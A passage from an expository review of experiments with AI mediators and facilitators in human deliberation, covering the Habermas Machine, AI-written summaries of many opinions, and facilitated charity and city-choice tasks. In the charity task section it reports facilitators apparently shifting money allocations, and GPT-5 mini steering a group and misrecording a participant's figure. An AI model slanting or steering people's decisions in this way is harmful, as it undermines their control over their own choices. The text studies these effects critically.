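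Jang and colleagues could compare only the panel's totals, because the organizers did not release individual answers from the later surveys. A simulation could match the 59.2% figure and still be wrong about which participants changed their minds in each direction. Checking this would require a poll that tracks each participant from the first questionnaire to the last and records their discussion group.

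## Tests of how AI drafts a group's consensus statement

Members of a human group can object to a statement that an AI mediator drafts for them. This only partly protects them from a slanted draft, because they choose among statements the mediator has already written in answer to a question someone else worded.

### How the Habermas Machine drafts a statement

Researchers at Google DeepMind named the Habermas Machine after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on small groups, usually of five people. Each question took about 15 minutes and went through six steps:

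1. Each member privately writes a short opinion on a question such as "should we lower the voting age to 16?" The opinions averaged 65 words.
2. A language model drafts 16 candidate group statements from the opinions. The model is a version of Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, which the researchers trained further on statements that earlier participants had rated highly.
3. A second, much smaller model reads each member's opinion and predicts how that member would rank the 16 candidates.
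4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner, as if the members had held an election. The machine repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several winners.
5. The members see these statements and rank them themselves. The same voting rule picks the group's choice.
6. Each member privately criticises that statement. The machine drafts revised statements from the opinions, the first winner and the critiques, and the members rank again. They then say whether they prefer the revised winner or the original one.

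The members never talk to one another and learn about each other's opinions only through the drafts, so the mediator's wording has more influence than a chairperson's summary would after an hour of conversation.

### Preferred drafts and slightly less divided groups

Tessler and colleagues ran the experiments with 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom and collected most of the data between January and August 2023. To compare the machine with people, they formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. They trained these mediators and promised them a bonus for every statement the group liked best. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human mediator's 44%.

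The human mediators were not professionals. This experiment left out the critiques, so it compares only first drafts. The machine's statements averaged 126 words, against 105 for the mediators' statements, and length affected the ratings. Members still agreed more strongly with the machine's statements after Tessler and colleagues adjusted for length. Another 155 people, who had not taken part in the discussions, found the machine's statements clearer and more informative. Their ratings showed no clear difference in whether the statements summarized the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

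The researchers measured agreement by asking people before and after the session whether they agreed with a position such as "Taxes are too high". A group's score is the percentage on the larger side minus the percentage on the smaller side, so a four-to-one split scores 60 and a unanimous group scores 100. The score rose by about eight points on average. In a group of five, one person moving from the minority to the majority raises the score by 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one such switch in every five discussions. The share of groups that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6% in the first of three samples.

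In a separate sample of 372 people, members rated one another's opinions but saw no group statement, and their agreement did not change. The convergence therefore seems to have come at least partly from the drafting, not just from reading other members' opinions. An exploratory analysis found similar convergence when members had preferred the human mediator's statement, so the effect may come from reading a good joint statement, whether a person or an AI writes it.

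### The weight of the minority

A mediator could raise agreement simply by writing what the majority thinks. To check for this, Tessler and colleagues converted every opinion and every group statement into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning. They then drew a line from the numbers for "No, I disagree" with the proposal to those for "Yes, I agree", and measured where each text fell along it. If a statement is a weighted average of the two camps, its position on the line is:

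position of statement = w × position of minority + (1 − w) × position of majority

The minorities in these groups averaged 29% of members. Their weight w was 0.29 in the first statements, matching their share of the group, and 0.36 in the revised statements. If the minority's position were 0 and the majority's were 100, the first statement would fall at 71 and the revised one at 64.

The researchers' explanation is that the first draft appeals to the majority, the minority objects, and the revision takes up the objections. A further experiment with 50 groups supports the claim that critiques matter. Everyone wrote critiques, but some revised statements came from a version of the machine that had not received them. Members preferred the statements that took the critiques into account.

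People's views nevertheless moved towards the majority more often than away from it. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%. The minority can therefore shrink even when the statement gives its views more than proportional weight.

The measure of weight is fairly rough. An opinion's position on the line correlated at 0.64 with the writer's rating of the proposal, so it accounts for about 41% of the variance in those ratings. The measure also reduces a paragraph to one number, so "We support a gradual change" and "Most of us support the change, but two of us oppose it" might fall at the same point, although only the second includes the disagreement.

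### What the experiments varied

No experiment in the main article reworded the question or the instruction to the drafting model while keeping the members' opinions the same. The table separates what Tessler and colleagues tested there from other choices that could change a statement.

| Choice | Tested | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Topics absent from the training data | The same question in two wordings |
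| Drafting instruction | Whether further training of the drafting model helps | Asking for a map of the disagreement instead of common ground |
| Predicted rankings | Whether selecting by predicted rankings helps | How often a wrong prediction changes the winner |
| Voting rule | | A different rule applied to the same rankings |
| Critiques | Drafts written with and without them | |

The question's wording can affect the statement by influencing what people write, and the drafting model may also respond to the wording directly if the prompt includes it. Everyone in a group reads the same wording, as in Druckman and Nelson's unmixed groups, where conversation did not remove the framing effect. Unlike a survey respondent, a member who dislikes the framing can say so in an opinion or a critique, but nobody has measured how often that happens or whether it helps.

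*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that the simulated election, which selects among the drafts, contributed most to producing statements that groups endorsed. An error in that step could therefore change the outcome more than a clumsy draft, which the machine can discard. According to *Habermas Machine*, an online summary that covers the paper's supplementary material, the researchers also asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to predict the rankings without special training, and it did considerably worse than the small trained model. A city council that builds its own mediator from an ordinary chatbot might therefore not get the same results.

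Other researchers could test the effect of the question's wording, because DeepMind has published the questions and participants' responses. They could give a drafting model the same five opinions on lowering the voting age under two headings, "Should we lower the voting age to 16?" and "Should we keep the voting age at 18?", and generate many statements under each to account for random variation. Giving human mediators the same two versions would measure the human effect, which is needed to calculate a magnitude ratio. Because the opinions would stay the same, this test would measure only how the wording affects drafting. Measuring the whole effect would require new groups to write their opinions under each wording.

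### Five movements in the direction of the statement

Tessler and colleagues also held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the population of the United Kingdom. Every group discussed the same nine questions over three weekly sessions. Opinion moved in the same direction across groups on five of the questions.

| Position that participants rated | Agreed before (%) | Agreed after (%) |
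|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60 | 75 |
| Make asylum easier to obtain | 39 | 51 |
| Encourage national pride | 42 | 57 |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77 | 85 |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75 | 80 |

The evidence for the last three is weaker than for the first two. The five positions don't belong to one political camp, which counts against a simple partisan bias in the machine. But in all five cases, opinion moved towards agreement with the position as worded. A session designed to find agreement might strengthen people's usual tendency to agree with survey statements. That tendency cannot be the whole explanation, because opinion on free childcare moved the other way, though not clearly, and opinion on Brexit did not move. Showing half of the participants a reversed position, as Pohl and colleagues did with basic income, would have distinguished a change of mind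 from a growing readiness to agree.

To look for a different cause, the researchers checked whether groups moved towards agreement more when the machine's statements leaned towards agreement, and found no clear relationship. The estimate was 0.11 with a standard error of 0.07, so the data fit anything from no relationship to one about twice as strong as the estimate. This makes a large effect of slanted drafts less likely but doesn't rule out a moderate one.

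### Summaries of hundreds of opinions

Five members can all check a statement against what they wrote, but when hundreds of people contribute, a short statement has little room for each opinion and nobody reads them all. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, studied this larger scale using a dataset called DeliberationBank. They asked 3,000 Americans for opinions on ten questions, with 300 people per question. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, then wrote 750 summaries from varying numbers of opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion on one question and rated a summary on how well it represented their view, how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it.

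The researchers trained a small model, DeliberationJudge, to predict these ratings. They used it to score summaries by 18 models, including GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, which newer models have since replaced. Average scores ranged from 0.550 for the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.622 for GPT-5-mini. One point on the five-point rating scale equals 0.125, so the best and worst summarizers differed by little more than half a point. Scores rose as the number of opinions increased from 10 to about 100, then levelled off.

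The instruction in this study was to write "an overall summary of the comments", with percentages instead of absolute numbers. The Habermas Machine's task is to write a statement that group members will endorse. A summary should report a 60% to 40% split, but a consensus statement may omit it, so good results on one task do not imply good results on the other.

The wording of some questions can influence the answers. One asks whether the government should accept "more refugees fleeing war or persecution", which includes a reason for saying yes. Another asks about "Trump's decision to cut academic funding", which invites people to respond to the president as well as the policy. Zhu and colleagues found that 11 of the 18 models scored better on questions with two opposing answers than on open-ended ones, and concluded that framing affects performance. But the two sets of questions also cover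 different topics, from vaccination to tipping, so the difference in scores could be due to format, topic or both.

### Who is missing from the summary

To study minority views, Zhu and colleagues collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked people whether their view differed from that of most Americans. Every summarizer represented the people who said yes less well than it represented the rest. The gap reached 0.08 on the question about tariffs, or about two-thirds of a rating point, and was about 0.02 on the question about how AI had changed people's lives.

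They then extended the analysis to all ten original questions, using a program that classed an opinion as a minority view if its meaning differed from that of most others. The average gap was 0.036, far larger than the 0.001 they found for randomly chosen groups of the same size, and it was similar for every summarizer (0.031 to 0.040). This equals about 0.3 rating points, so the summaries still covered minority views, but somewhat less well than other opinions.

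Whether this gap is unfair depends on what a summary should do. If 90 people oppose a tariff because of prices and 10 support it because of jobs, a summary that gives each camp space in proportion to its size will match the typical opponent better than the typical supporter. It would show a minority gap even though it weights people equally, as the Habermas Machine's first drafts did. Removing the gap would require giving each supporter more space than each opponent. That might be right if the supporters raise an argument that nobody else mentions, but accuracy scores can't determine how much representation each side should get.

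The automatic method also classes an opinion as a minority view because it is unusual, and unusual texts are almost by definition hard to cover, and some may be off topic. Asking people whether they hold a minority view avoids that problem, but they could be wrong about what most Americans think, and the study counted everyone who was unsure as part of the majority.

### Why model judges disagree with people

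Both results rely on DeliberationJudge, since no person rated these summaries. Zhu and colleagues built it because ordinary chatbots' ratings did not match people's closely. When chatbots were given the same instructions as the human raters, their ratings never correlated with the human ratings at more than 0.4, so they explained at most 16% of the variation in them. With five worked examples, GPT-5 reached a correlation of 0.42 for how well a summary represented a person's view, but only 0.12 for how informative it was.

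The researchers attribute the poor results to biases and instability in the chatbots, but the task may also explain some of them. Each person rated a summary after writing an opinion on the subject, and people may give a summary a lower rating if it leaves out their own argument. A chatbot receives the opinion as text and has no stake in it. People who hold the same view can also rate the same summary differently, and no judge can predict that variation.

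DeliberationJudge did better, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.50 for the four ratings. It still leaves about three-quarters of the variation unexplained, and its rank correlations fell to between 0.05 and 0.23 on two new questions, about phones in schools and flexible work. It is therefore not reliable enough to certify a summary on a new topic without fresh human ratings. It may also be less accurate for unusual opinions, because its training data contained fewer of them. If so, part of the minority gap comes from the judge rather than the summaries. Asking people with minority views to rate the summaries would settle this.

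### The order of the opinions

Zhu and colleagues tested whether an opinion's position in a list affects how well a model's summary represents it, and concluded that position was not a major source of bias. GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-30B summarized 500 and then 1,000 opinions on two topics, and the researchers found no consistent pattern of the summaries representing opinions near the start of the list better than those near the end. Earlier experiments had found that the order of answers and of legal evidence can change a model's verdict, so the order in which a drafter receives opinions might also have mattered. The paper's own introduction names sensitivity to order among the biases of summarizers.

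Testing whether a summary favours opinions at either end of a list doesn't fully show whether order matters, because shuffling the list might still change which arguments the summary emphasizes. A direct test would give a model the same opinions in several orders and compare the summaries with repeated summaries of one order. Any effect could be larger in small groups, where each opinion makes up more of the prompt. Five opinions have only 120 possible orders, so researchers could test them all.

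### Opinions written for absent people

Working with large groups also makes it tempting to have a model write the members' opinions as well as the group statement. Tessler and colleagues' 2026 essay cites work by Jarrett and colleagues on language models that represent individuals' judgments in group decisions. The Habermas Machine already does this in a limited way by predicting each member's vote from a paragraph of text. Its members vote soon afterwards and can overrule the prediction, but when a model represents someone who is absent, any errors it makes go straight into the group statement.

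A researcher could test an AI representative by replacing one person's opinion with the representative's version and checking whether the mediator's consensus statement changes. In a group of five, the other four opinions would stay the same, and the researcher would compare the new statements with repeated drafts from the original five. The researcher could then vary the representative's instructions, telling it to report the person's beliefs, defend her interests, or help the group agree. All three instructions sound reasonable, but the third would probably weaken her objections before the mediator started drafting.

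The closest evidence comes from HABERMOLT, where agents wrote more similar opinions from their notes alone than after an interview. This finding concerns the information an agent had, not the wording of its instructions. If the finding holds, a mediator would find agreement more easily among the notes-only opinions, partly because the agents had already removed some of the disagreement. An agent that knows little about its user may also fall back on the model's default view, as simulated participants often did in group discussions.

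Users can correct what their agents write, which is an advantage over simulation, but only if they check it. A user may accept a well-written opinion on a subject she has hardly considered, and the platform would then record it as her view even though she had never thought it before.

### Is agreement the right target?

Several critics object that building a machine to find agreement assumes a particular view of what deliberation is for. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, examines the idea of democracy built into the Habermas Machine and argues that such tools reflect their designers' preferences about what democracy needs. Designers who see disagreement as the problem will aim for a statement that most people will sign, while someone who thinks politics should make conflicts visible would want a different text from the same opinions. *Computation and Deliberation*,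 a Communications of the ACM blog post about the experiment, argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation, which a procedure without conversation largely leaves out.

Spang and Coeckelbergh's letter to *Science*, *A fair Habermas Machine should account for unequal stakes*, raises a further problem, that of unequal stakes. The simulated election gives every member one vote. If a group is discussing whether to close a special school, the mother of a pupil has the same vote as each of four taxpayers, though the decision will affect her far more. A consensus statement could reflect all five opinions in exact proportion and still seem unjust to her.

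Tessler and colleagues, the machine's designers, reply in their 2026 essay that people can have common ground without sharing beliefs. They take the term from linguistics, where it means the propositions that people accept for the sake of a conversation without necessarily believing them. A statement of common ground could therefore record that a group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, and so set the agenda for the next discussion. People might also accept a result because they consider the process fair. The designers add that the machine's statements are proposals for people to criticise and reject, and that the role of AI should not be to "collapse opinions into a forced perspective".

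This reply is convincing about what such a system could do, but less so about the system they tested, because its training rewarded statements that people agreed with and its elections picked the statements that members were predicted to prefer. An honest account of a deep division can win only if members prefer it to a hopeful compromise. Some may, and the 2024 article suggests that members sometimes endorse a statement as a fair record of a settled disagreement. Showing how much the mediator's goal affects the verdict would require an experiment that gives the same opinions to a mediator instructed to seek agreement and to one instructed to describe disagreement.

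The designers expect the pressure towards agreement to grow with the size of the group, and they warn that optimizing for endorsement among large numbers of people might produce short, bland statements. One remedy they propose is to draft the statement in stages. A thousand residents would form 100 tables of ten, and the machine would draft a statement for each table, combine these in clusters of ten, and then combine the ten results. People could inspect the result at each stage. The seating would then become another framing choice. If 100 dissenters sit one to a table, each is outnumbered nine to one in the first draft, and a view that drops out there cannot return later, whereas if they fill ten tables, ten of the 100 statements will express their view.

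### What a voting rule can guarantee

The step that chooses among candidate statements is the easiest to analyse because it follows an explicit rule. The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, which compares the candidates in pairs. A statement that beats every other one wins. If the results form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the method compares the strength of the chains of victories that connect the candidates.

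The voting rule can change which statement wins even when everyone's ranking stays the same. Suppose three members of a group want penalties for polluters and two do not. The candidate statements are a firm call for penalties (P), a compromise (M) and a call for voluntary efforts (V). The three rank them P, M, V, and the two rank them M, V, P. The Schulze method picks P, which beats each alternative by three votes to two. The Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second, so M wins with 7 points, ahead of P with 6 and V with 2. A rule that makes the least satisfied member as satisfied as possible also picks M, because nobody ranks it last.

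The designers still had a good reason to choose the Schulze method. A language model often writes several nearly identical statements, and the method's result does not depend on how many copies there are. Suppose the model adds a close copy of P and everyone ranks it just below P. With four candidates, the Borda count gives three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third. P now gets 11 points and M gets 9, so the copy has changed the Borda winner although nobody's opinion has changed. The Schulze method picks P with or without the copy.

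In this example, the method that resists copies also gives a bare majority its favourite text. The proportionate weights in the experiments suggest that the machine did not usually return one-sided statements, but that result depended on which candidates the model wrote and how members ranked them, and the voting rule did not ensure it. Tessler and colleagues point out that designers could change the rule to give minorities more influence, and that an earlier version of the system, by Bakker and colleagues, tried rules ranging from weighting everyone equally to considering only the most dissatisfied member. Those rules used the predicted strength of people's preferences, which may reward exaggeration. Rankings limit exaggeration, though a participant can still misstate an opinion to influence the draft.

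Voting theorists have looked for firmer protection by choosing several statements instead of one. Fish and colleagues, whose work the designers cite, use language models to write a set of statements that shows the full range of a group's views. They seek to guarantee a form of proportional representation. In a basic version, a group of n people receives k statements. If at least n/k of them would all approve of some statement, at least one of those people must approve of a statement in the set. With six people and three statements, the guarantee covers any two dissenters who share a view.

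With a single statement, n/k equals n, so the same guarantee applies only when there is a statement all six people could approve. It does not protect a minority of two. Requiring one consensus text therefore limits what any rule of this kind can guarantee, however the text is drafted.

A voting rule's guarantee also depends on the candidate statements and predicted rankings it is given. The Habermas Machine had no mechanism to make its candidates diverse, beyond preventing exact repetition. If all 16 drafts use the question's framing, even a perfectly fair election will select a statement that uses it. The predicted rankings can also be wrong. Tessler and colleagues note that language models may predict preferences less accurately for people who write in non-standard English, in which case the rule would be applied to inaccurate rankings for those people. They suggest letting members see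 and correct their predicted rankings. This would help with the votes, but members would also need to be able to add their own statements to correct the set of candidates.

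## Randomized experiments with AI facilitators in human groups

Researchers usually call a mediator a facilitator when it guides a live discussion rather than drafting a statement from written opinions. In the experiments below, people make the decisions and researchers randomly assign groups or rounds to different kinds of facilitation, so any difference in verdicts that chance cannot explain must come from the facilitation. A simulation cannot establish that facilitation changes people's verdicts, because simulated participants may react to a facilitator in ways that people do not.

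### Dividing $7,200 among nine charities

Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, asked groups of three to divide real money among charities such as WildAid, Clean Ocean Action and the Global Fund for Women. They ran two studies in November 2025 with 879 participants, a few of whom took part twice. In each of three rounds, the members of a group privately divided a budget among three of nine charities, discussed it by text for five minutes and privately divided it again. The donations totaled $7,200, and groups whose members agreed more closely had more influence over where the money went.

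The study with 204 participants varied the facilitator model among Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini, all of which now have successors. Each model received the same short prompt to help the group explore its options and agree on an exact split.

The study with 675 participants used only Gemini and varied the prompt. Each group had one round without a facilitator and one round with each of two prompts. The summarization prompt told Gemini to restate viewpoints, point out agreement and never suggest numbers. The principles prompt told it to speak only when it detected one of six problems, such as one member dominating or the group agreeing without giving reasons.

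The table shows how far agreement rose during a discussion, on a scale from 0 to 100, with standard errors in brackets. It also shows how much the facilitator and the three members wrote.

| Facilitator | Rise in agreement | Words by facilitator | Words by members |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9 (2.2) | 0 | 134 |
| Gemini, summarization prompt | 31.8 (2.0) | 186 | 128 |
| Gemini, principles prompt | 26.4 (2.0) | 120 | 132 |
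| Gemini, short prompt | 26.2 (4.2) | 539 | 116 |
| Claude, short prompt | 27.9 (4.2) | 226 | 122 |
| GPT-5 mini, short prompt | 17.3 (4.1) | 579 | 100 |

Parisi and colleagues compared two prompts with unfacilitated rounds, and neither significantly improved agreement. There was little room for improvement, because the median score after an unfacilitated discussion was already 100. The study that tested three models with the short prompt included no unfacilitated rounds, so its results are only roughly comparable with the first row.

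At the end, participants still preferred the facilitated rounds, and many said that the facilitator made sure everyone was heard. But in ratings taken straight after each round, agreement with "I felt heard and understood" averaged 4.5 out of 5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with either prompt. Messages were also spread about as unevenly among members with a facilitator as without one. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion". The term may be too harsh, since a facilitator who repeats a quiet member's point can make her feel included even if she writes no more than usual.

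### Where the money moved

Facilitation seemed to change some allocations. After discussion, the Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less with the principles prompt than without a facilitator, and 3.8 points less with the summarization prompt. The average charity received a third of a round's budget, so 5.5 points is about a sixth of a typical share. In the study that varied the model, groups with Gemini gave more to the International Fund for Animal Welfare than unfacilitated groups did, but the unfacilitated groups came from the other study. Shifts tended to be larger for charities whose allocations varied more among unfacilitated participants.

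This analysis was exploratory, and Parisi and colleagues did not choose their sample size to detect such shifts. Comparing nine charities under two prompts gives 18 chances of a false positive, but chance is unlikely to explain both results on the women's charity, where the reported p-values are below 0.001. Those p-values may be too small, because three people who have just talked tend to give similar answers, and a test that treats them as independent overstates the evidence. Each group considered each charity only once, so there are about 75 groups per condition for each charity.

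The comparison also uses only the allocations made after discussion. If the groups with the principles prompt happened to start out less generous to the women's charity, part of the gap existed before the facilitator wrote anything. Subtracting each participant's first allocation from the second would remove this problem, and Parisi and colleagues collected both.

They suggest that facilitators move money by repeating participants' unusual proposals, which then become reference points for the group. In one discussion of two animal charities and one for orphans, a participant proposed a 40/40/20 split and another mentioned having chosen 50/50/0. Gemini kept returning to 50/50/0 until everyone accepted it. All three members had said they favoured animals, though, so they might have agreed on that split anyway.

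This explanation does not account for the direction of the shift, because repeating unusual proposals would lower a charity's average share only if most of those proposals gave it a low share. The women's charity also lost more under the principles prompt, although Parisi and colleagues noticed the repetition particularly under the summarization prompt.

The wording of the prompts may have contributed. The summarization prompt describes the facilitator as neutral, but one of its sample replies contrasts "urgent humanitarian support" with "long-term environmental protection", and another suggests that everyone wants to "help people over planet". A charity for women's rights fits neither contrast well. These examples are emphasis framing within the facilitator's instructions, but they cannot be the whole explanation either, because the principles prompt contains none.

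GPT-5 mini influenced one discussion more directly. It opened by proposing three splits, including one labelled "urgent need" that gave half the money to aid for Sudan, and a participant chose that option by its letter. Later, another participant asked for 20% for the rainforest charity, but GPT-5 mini recorded 40%. The compromise it then proposed gave the rainforest about 7 percentage points too much and Sudan about 7 too little. Time ran out seconds later. A participant who trusted the arithmetic could have acted on the model's mistake.

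### More facts, the same decision

No allocation among the charities is objectively correct, so the loss to the women's charity cannot be called an error. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026; results first released in 2025) used a task with a best answer. Groups of five had ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. Each city had ten facts, which were good, bad or neutral. With good facts counted as +1 and bad ones as −1, Eldoron scored 6, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0. But each member received only some of the facts, chosen so that Myloria looked best. A group could discover Eldoron's advantage only by pooling what its members knew.

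Each of the 281 groups had either no facilitator, a single message encouraging people to share information, a human facilitator, or GPT-4o as facilitator. The human and AI facilitators received the same core instruction, to make sure everyone was heard and to keep track of pros and cons.

| Facilitation | Extra facts shared | Groups where all contributed a new fact | Groups choosing Eldoron |
|---|---|---|---|
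| None | | 39% | 31% |
| One message | 1.3 | 44% | 21% |
| Human | 0.4 | 47% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 2.9 | 61% | 23% |

GPT-4o increased the number of facts shared by a fairly large amount (d = 0.61), and it seems to have done so partly by drawing in members who would otherwise have added nothing. It addressed a particular member in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the human facilitators. This kind of influence is easy to defend because it gave the group more information without telling it what to choose.

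The experiment also allows a comparison between AI and human facilitators. Their effects clearly differed, by 2.5 facts, but the human effect of 0.4 facts is too uncertain for a meaningful ratio of the two. Some of the difference may come from the schedule, because the software made GPT-4o post every 90 seconds, while the human facilitators, who were not professionals, decided when to write.

The extra facts did not lead to better decisions. The differences in the last column are small enough to be due to chance. A simple count of the facts mentioned put Eldoron ahead in 63% of the groups with GPT-4o and 60% of those without a facilitator, so the added information hardly changed which city the shared evidence favoured. Groups also seemed to give facts about Myloria more weight than facts about Eldoron. A designer who measures only how much information people share could therefore overestimate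 a facilitator's effect on the decision.

### A conversation before the discussion

An AI can also influence people before they meet. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), or police use of live facial recognition.

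Participants read a neutral introduction and rated the policy on a seven-point scale. For the next seven minutes, some talked to the model Gemma 4 31B, which had instructions to ask about their views, their assumptions and the other side's reasoning without pushing them in any direction. Others answered similar questions in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video. Everyone then rated the policy again, discussed it in their groups and gave a final rating. The table shows the average size of the rating changes, whether up or down.

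| | AI conversation | Written reflection | Unrelated video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change before the discussion | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Participants whose rating changed | 30% | 23% | 17% |
| Change from first to final rating | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

The video provides a baseline, like Wali and Tayyab's articles on pasta and chess. People who watched it changed their ratings by 0.24 points without learning anything about the policy, so the AI conversation added about 0.18 points to that baseline and written reflection added about 0.06.

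Li and colleagues acknowledge that the additional change could be useful reflection or "undesirable AI steering". They lean towards reflection because the total change by the end was about the same in all three conditions. That comparison is weak evidence by itself, because it ignores direction and two groups can move equally far in opposite directions. Their finding that the direction of change did not differ between conditions is more reassuring, but it covers only one set of instructions. A stronger test would have the AI ask some participants first about wrongful arrests and others first about unsolved crimes, then compare the groups' final ratings.

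Discussions were better after the AI conversations, on an index that gives higher scores for justified arguments, respect and attempts to find agreement. Scores were 0.31 standard deviations higher than after the video and 0.27 higher than after written reflection, with the improvement concentrated in groups whose members disagreed at the start. However, Gemma 4 31B both held the conversations and scored the discussions. Li and colleagues checked its scores against another model's and against human judgments of 108 messages. These checks generally support the scores, but they could miss a slight preference by Gemma for arguments in a style that participants had picked up from it.

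### Deliberative polls as a standard for influence

Judging whether a chatbot has helped people reflect or has steered them requires a standard for acceptable influence. DeliberationBench, the benchmark behind Hewitt and colleagues' experiment with chatbot conversations, uses deliberative polling as that standard. It counts in a chatbot's favour if people who discuss a proposal with it tend to change their opinions as participants in a deliberative poll did, while a different pattern of change is a reason to investigate.

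The six models did fairly well by this standard, because their effects correlated with those of the polls even when Hewitt and colleagues separately analyzed people with different party loyalties or initial views. The models had similar effects on opinion overall, although participants rated conversations with GPT-5 as less accurate, compelling and enjoyable than those with most of the other models. Users' ratings of a chatbot may therefore be a poor guide to how it influences them, which is consistent with the gap between preferences and outcomes in the charity experiments.

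A correlation across dozens of proposals is a lenient test, though, because it would hardly change if a model pushed people hard on one proposal and behaved well on the rest. The standard is also only as complete as the poll's briefing, so a chatbot that mentioned an option the briefing left out might look suspect for giving people better information. Hewitt and colleagues accept that a model may sometimes influence people better than a poll would, and advise developers not to train models to match the polls.

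The polls also go out of date. Hewitt and colleagues left out many questions, including those on immigration, because the relevant facts had changed within a few years. They also tested only private conversations, so a facilitator could pass the benchmark for its effect on individuals and still change how a group treats a minority. Researchers could extend the benchmark by giving facilitated groups the same proposals and comparing their shifts with those in the polls.

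### AI participants without a mediator's role

An AI can influence a group without guiding it. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) mixed people with AI agents running on Qwen2.5-VL-32B in sessions of 24 players. Everyone saw the same abstract figure made of geometric pieces. In each of 40 rounds, players were paired at random, and each wrote a sentence describing the figure and then read their partner's. They earned more money when the two descriptions were more similar. Players knew that some partners might be AI.

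Final descriptions were 8% more alike with three agents in the session than with none. They were 23% less alike with eight agents and 15% less alike with twelve. With 18 agents, similarity was slightly higher than in the all-human session, but the descriptions had become mostly geometric. Players settled on words such as "rabbit" and "sit" with three agents, and on words such as "triangle" and "asymmetrical" with 18. The average fell from 0.80 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 (purely geometric descriptions) to 1 (vivid comparisons with real things).

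Agents wrote three-quarters of the descriptions in that last session, but that does not explain the whole fall. If the six people had kept averaging 0.80, the overall average could not have dropped below 0.20. The people seem to have adopted the agents' style, and they agreed less with the final description than people in the session with three agents did. Chen and colleagues say the agents were influential because their descriptions were similar from the start and changed less than people's did.

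Judging from the numbers of participants, Chen and colleagues seem to have run only one session for each share of agents. This is a serious weakness, because a phrase that catches on early can spread through a whole session, so two all-human sessions might also end with quite different levels of agreement. The measure of agreement also includes the agents. With 18 agents, more than half of the pairs compared consist of two agents and only 5% consist of two people. The most secure result is the very large change in style, but the task was to describe a shape, which is very different from judging a policy.

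### Changing only the instructions

Chen and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of an AI's instructions. In further sessions with eight agents, they added a short passage to the agents' prompt and changed nothing else. Final agreement was 10% lower with an instruction to keep their own wording than without the added passage. Agreement did not clearly change with an instruction to imitate their partners. Both passages altered how stubborn the agents were, not how they framed the subject, and each again seems to have been tested in only one session.

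The charity experiments come less close because the summarization and principles prompts differ in when the facilitator speaks, what it looks for and what it says. A cleaner test would keep the summarization prompt and change only its sample replies, contrasting emergency aid with the environment in one version and with equal rights in the other. Human facilitators could receive the same two versions for comparison.

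Such a test would be expensive if the effect is small. Parisi and colleagues used 225 groups to look for effects of about 0.2 standard deviations on agreement. Detecting an effect half as large would take four times as many, or 900 groups and 2,700 people, and the human facilitators would add to the cost.

Longer discussions would raise the cost further and could change the result in either direction. The groups had five minutes to divide the money and ten to choose a city, compared with four days for the deliberative poll in Dallas. Participants would have more time to notice a slanted summary and object to it, but the facilitator would also have more opportunities to repeat it.
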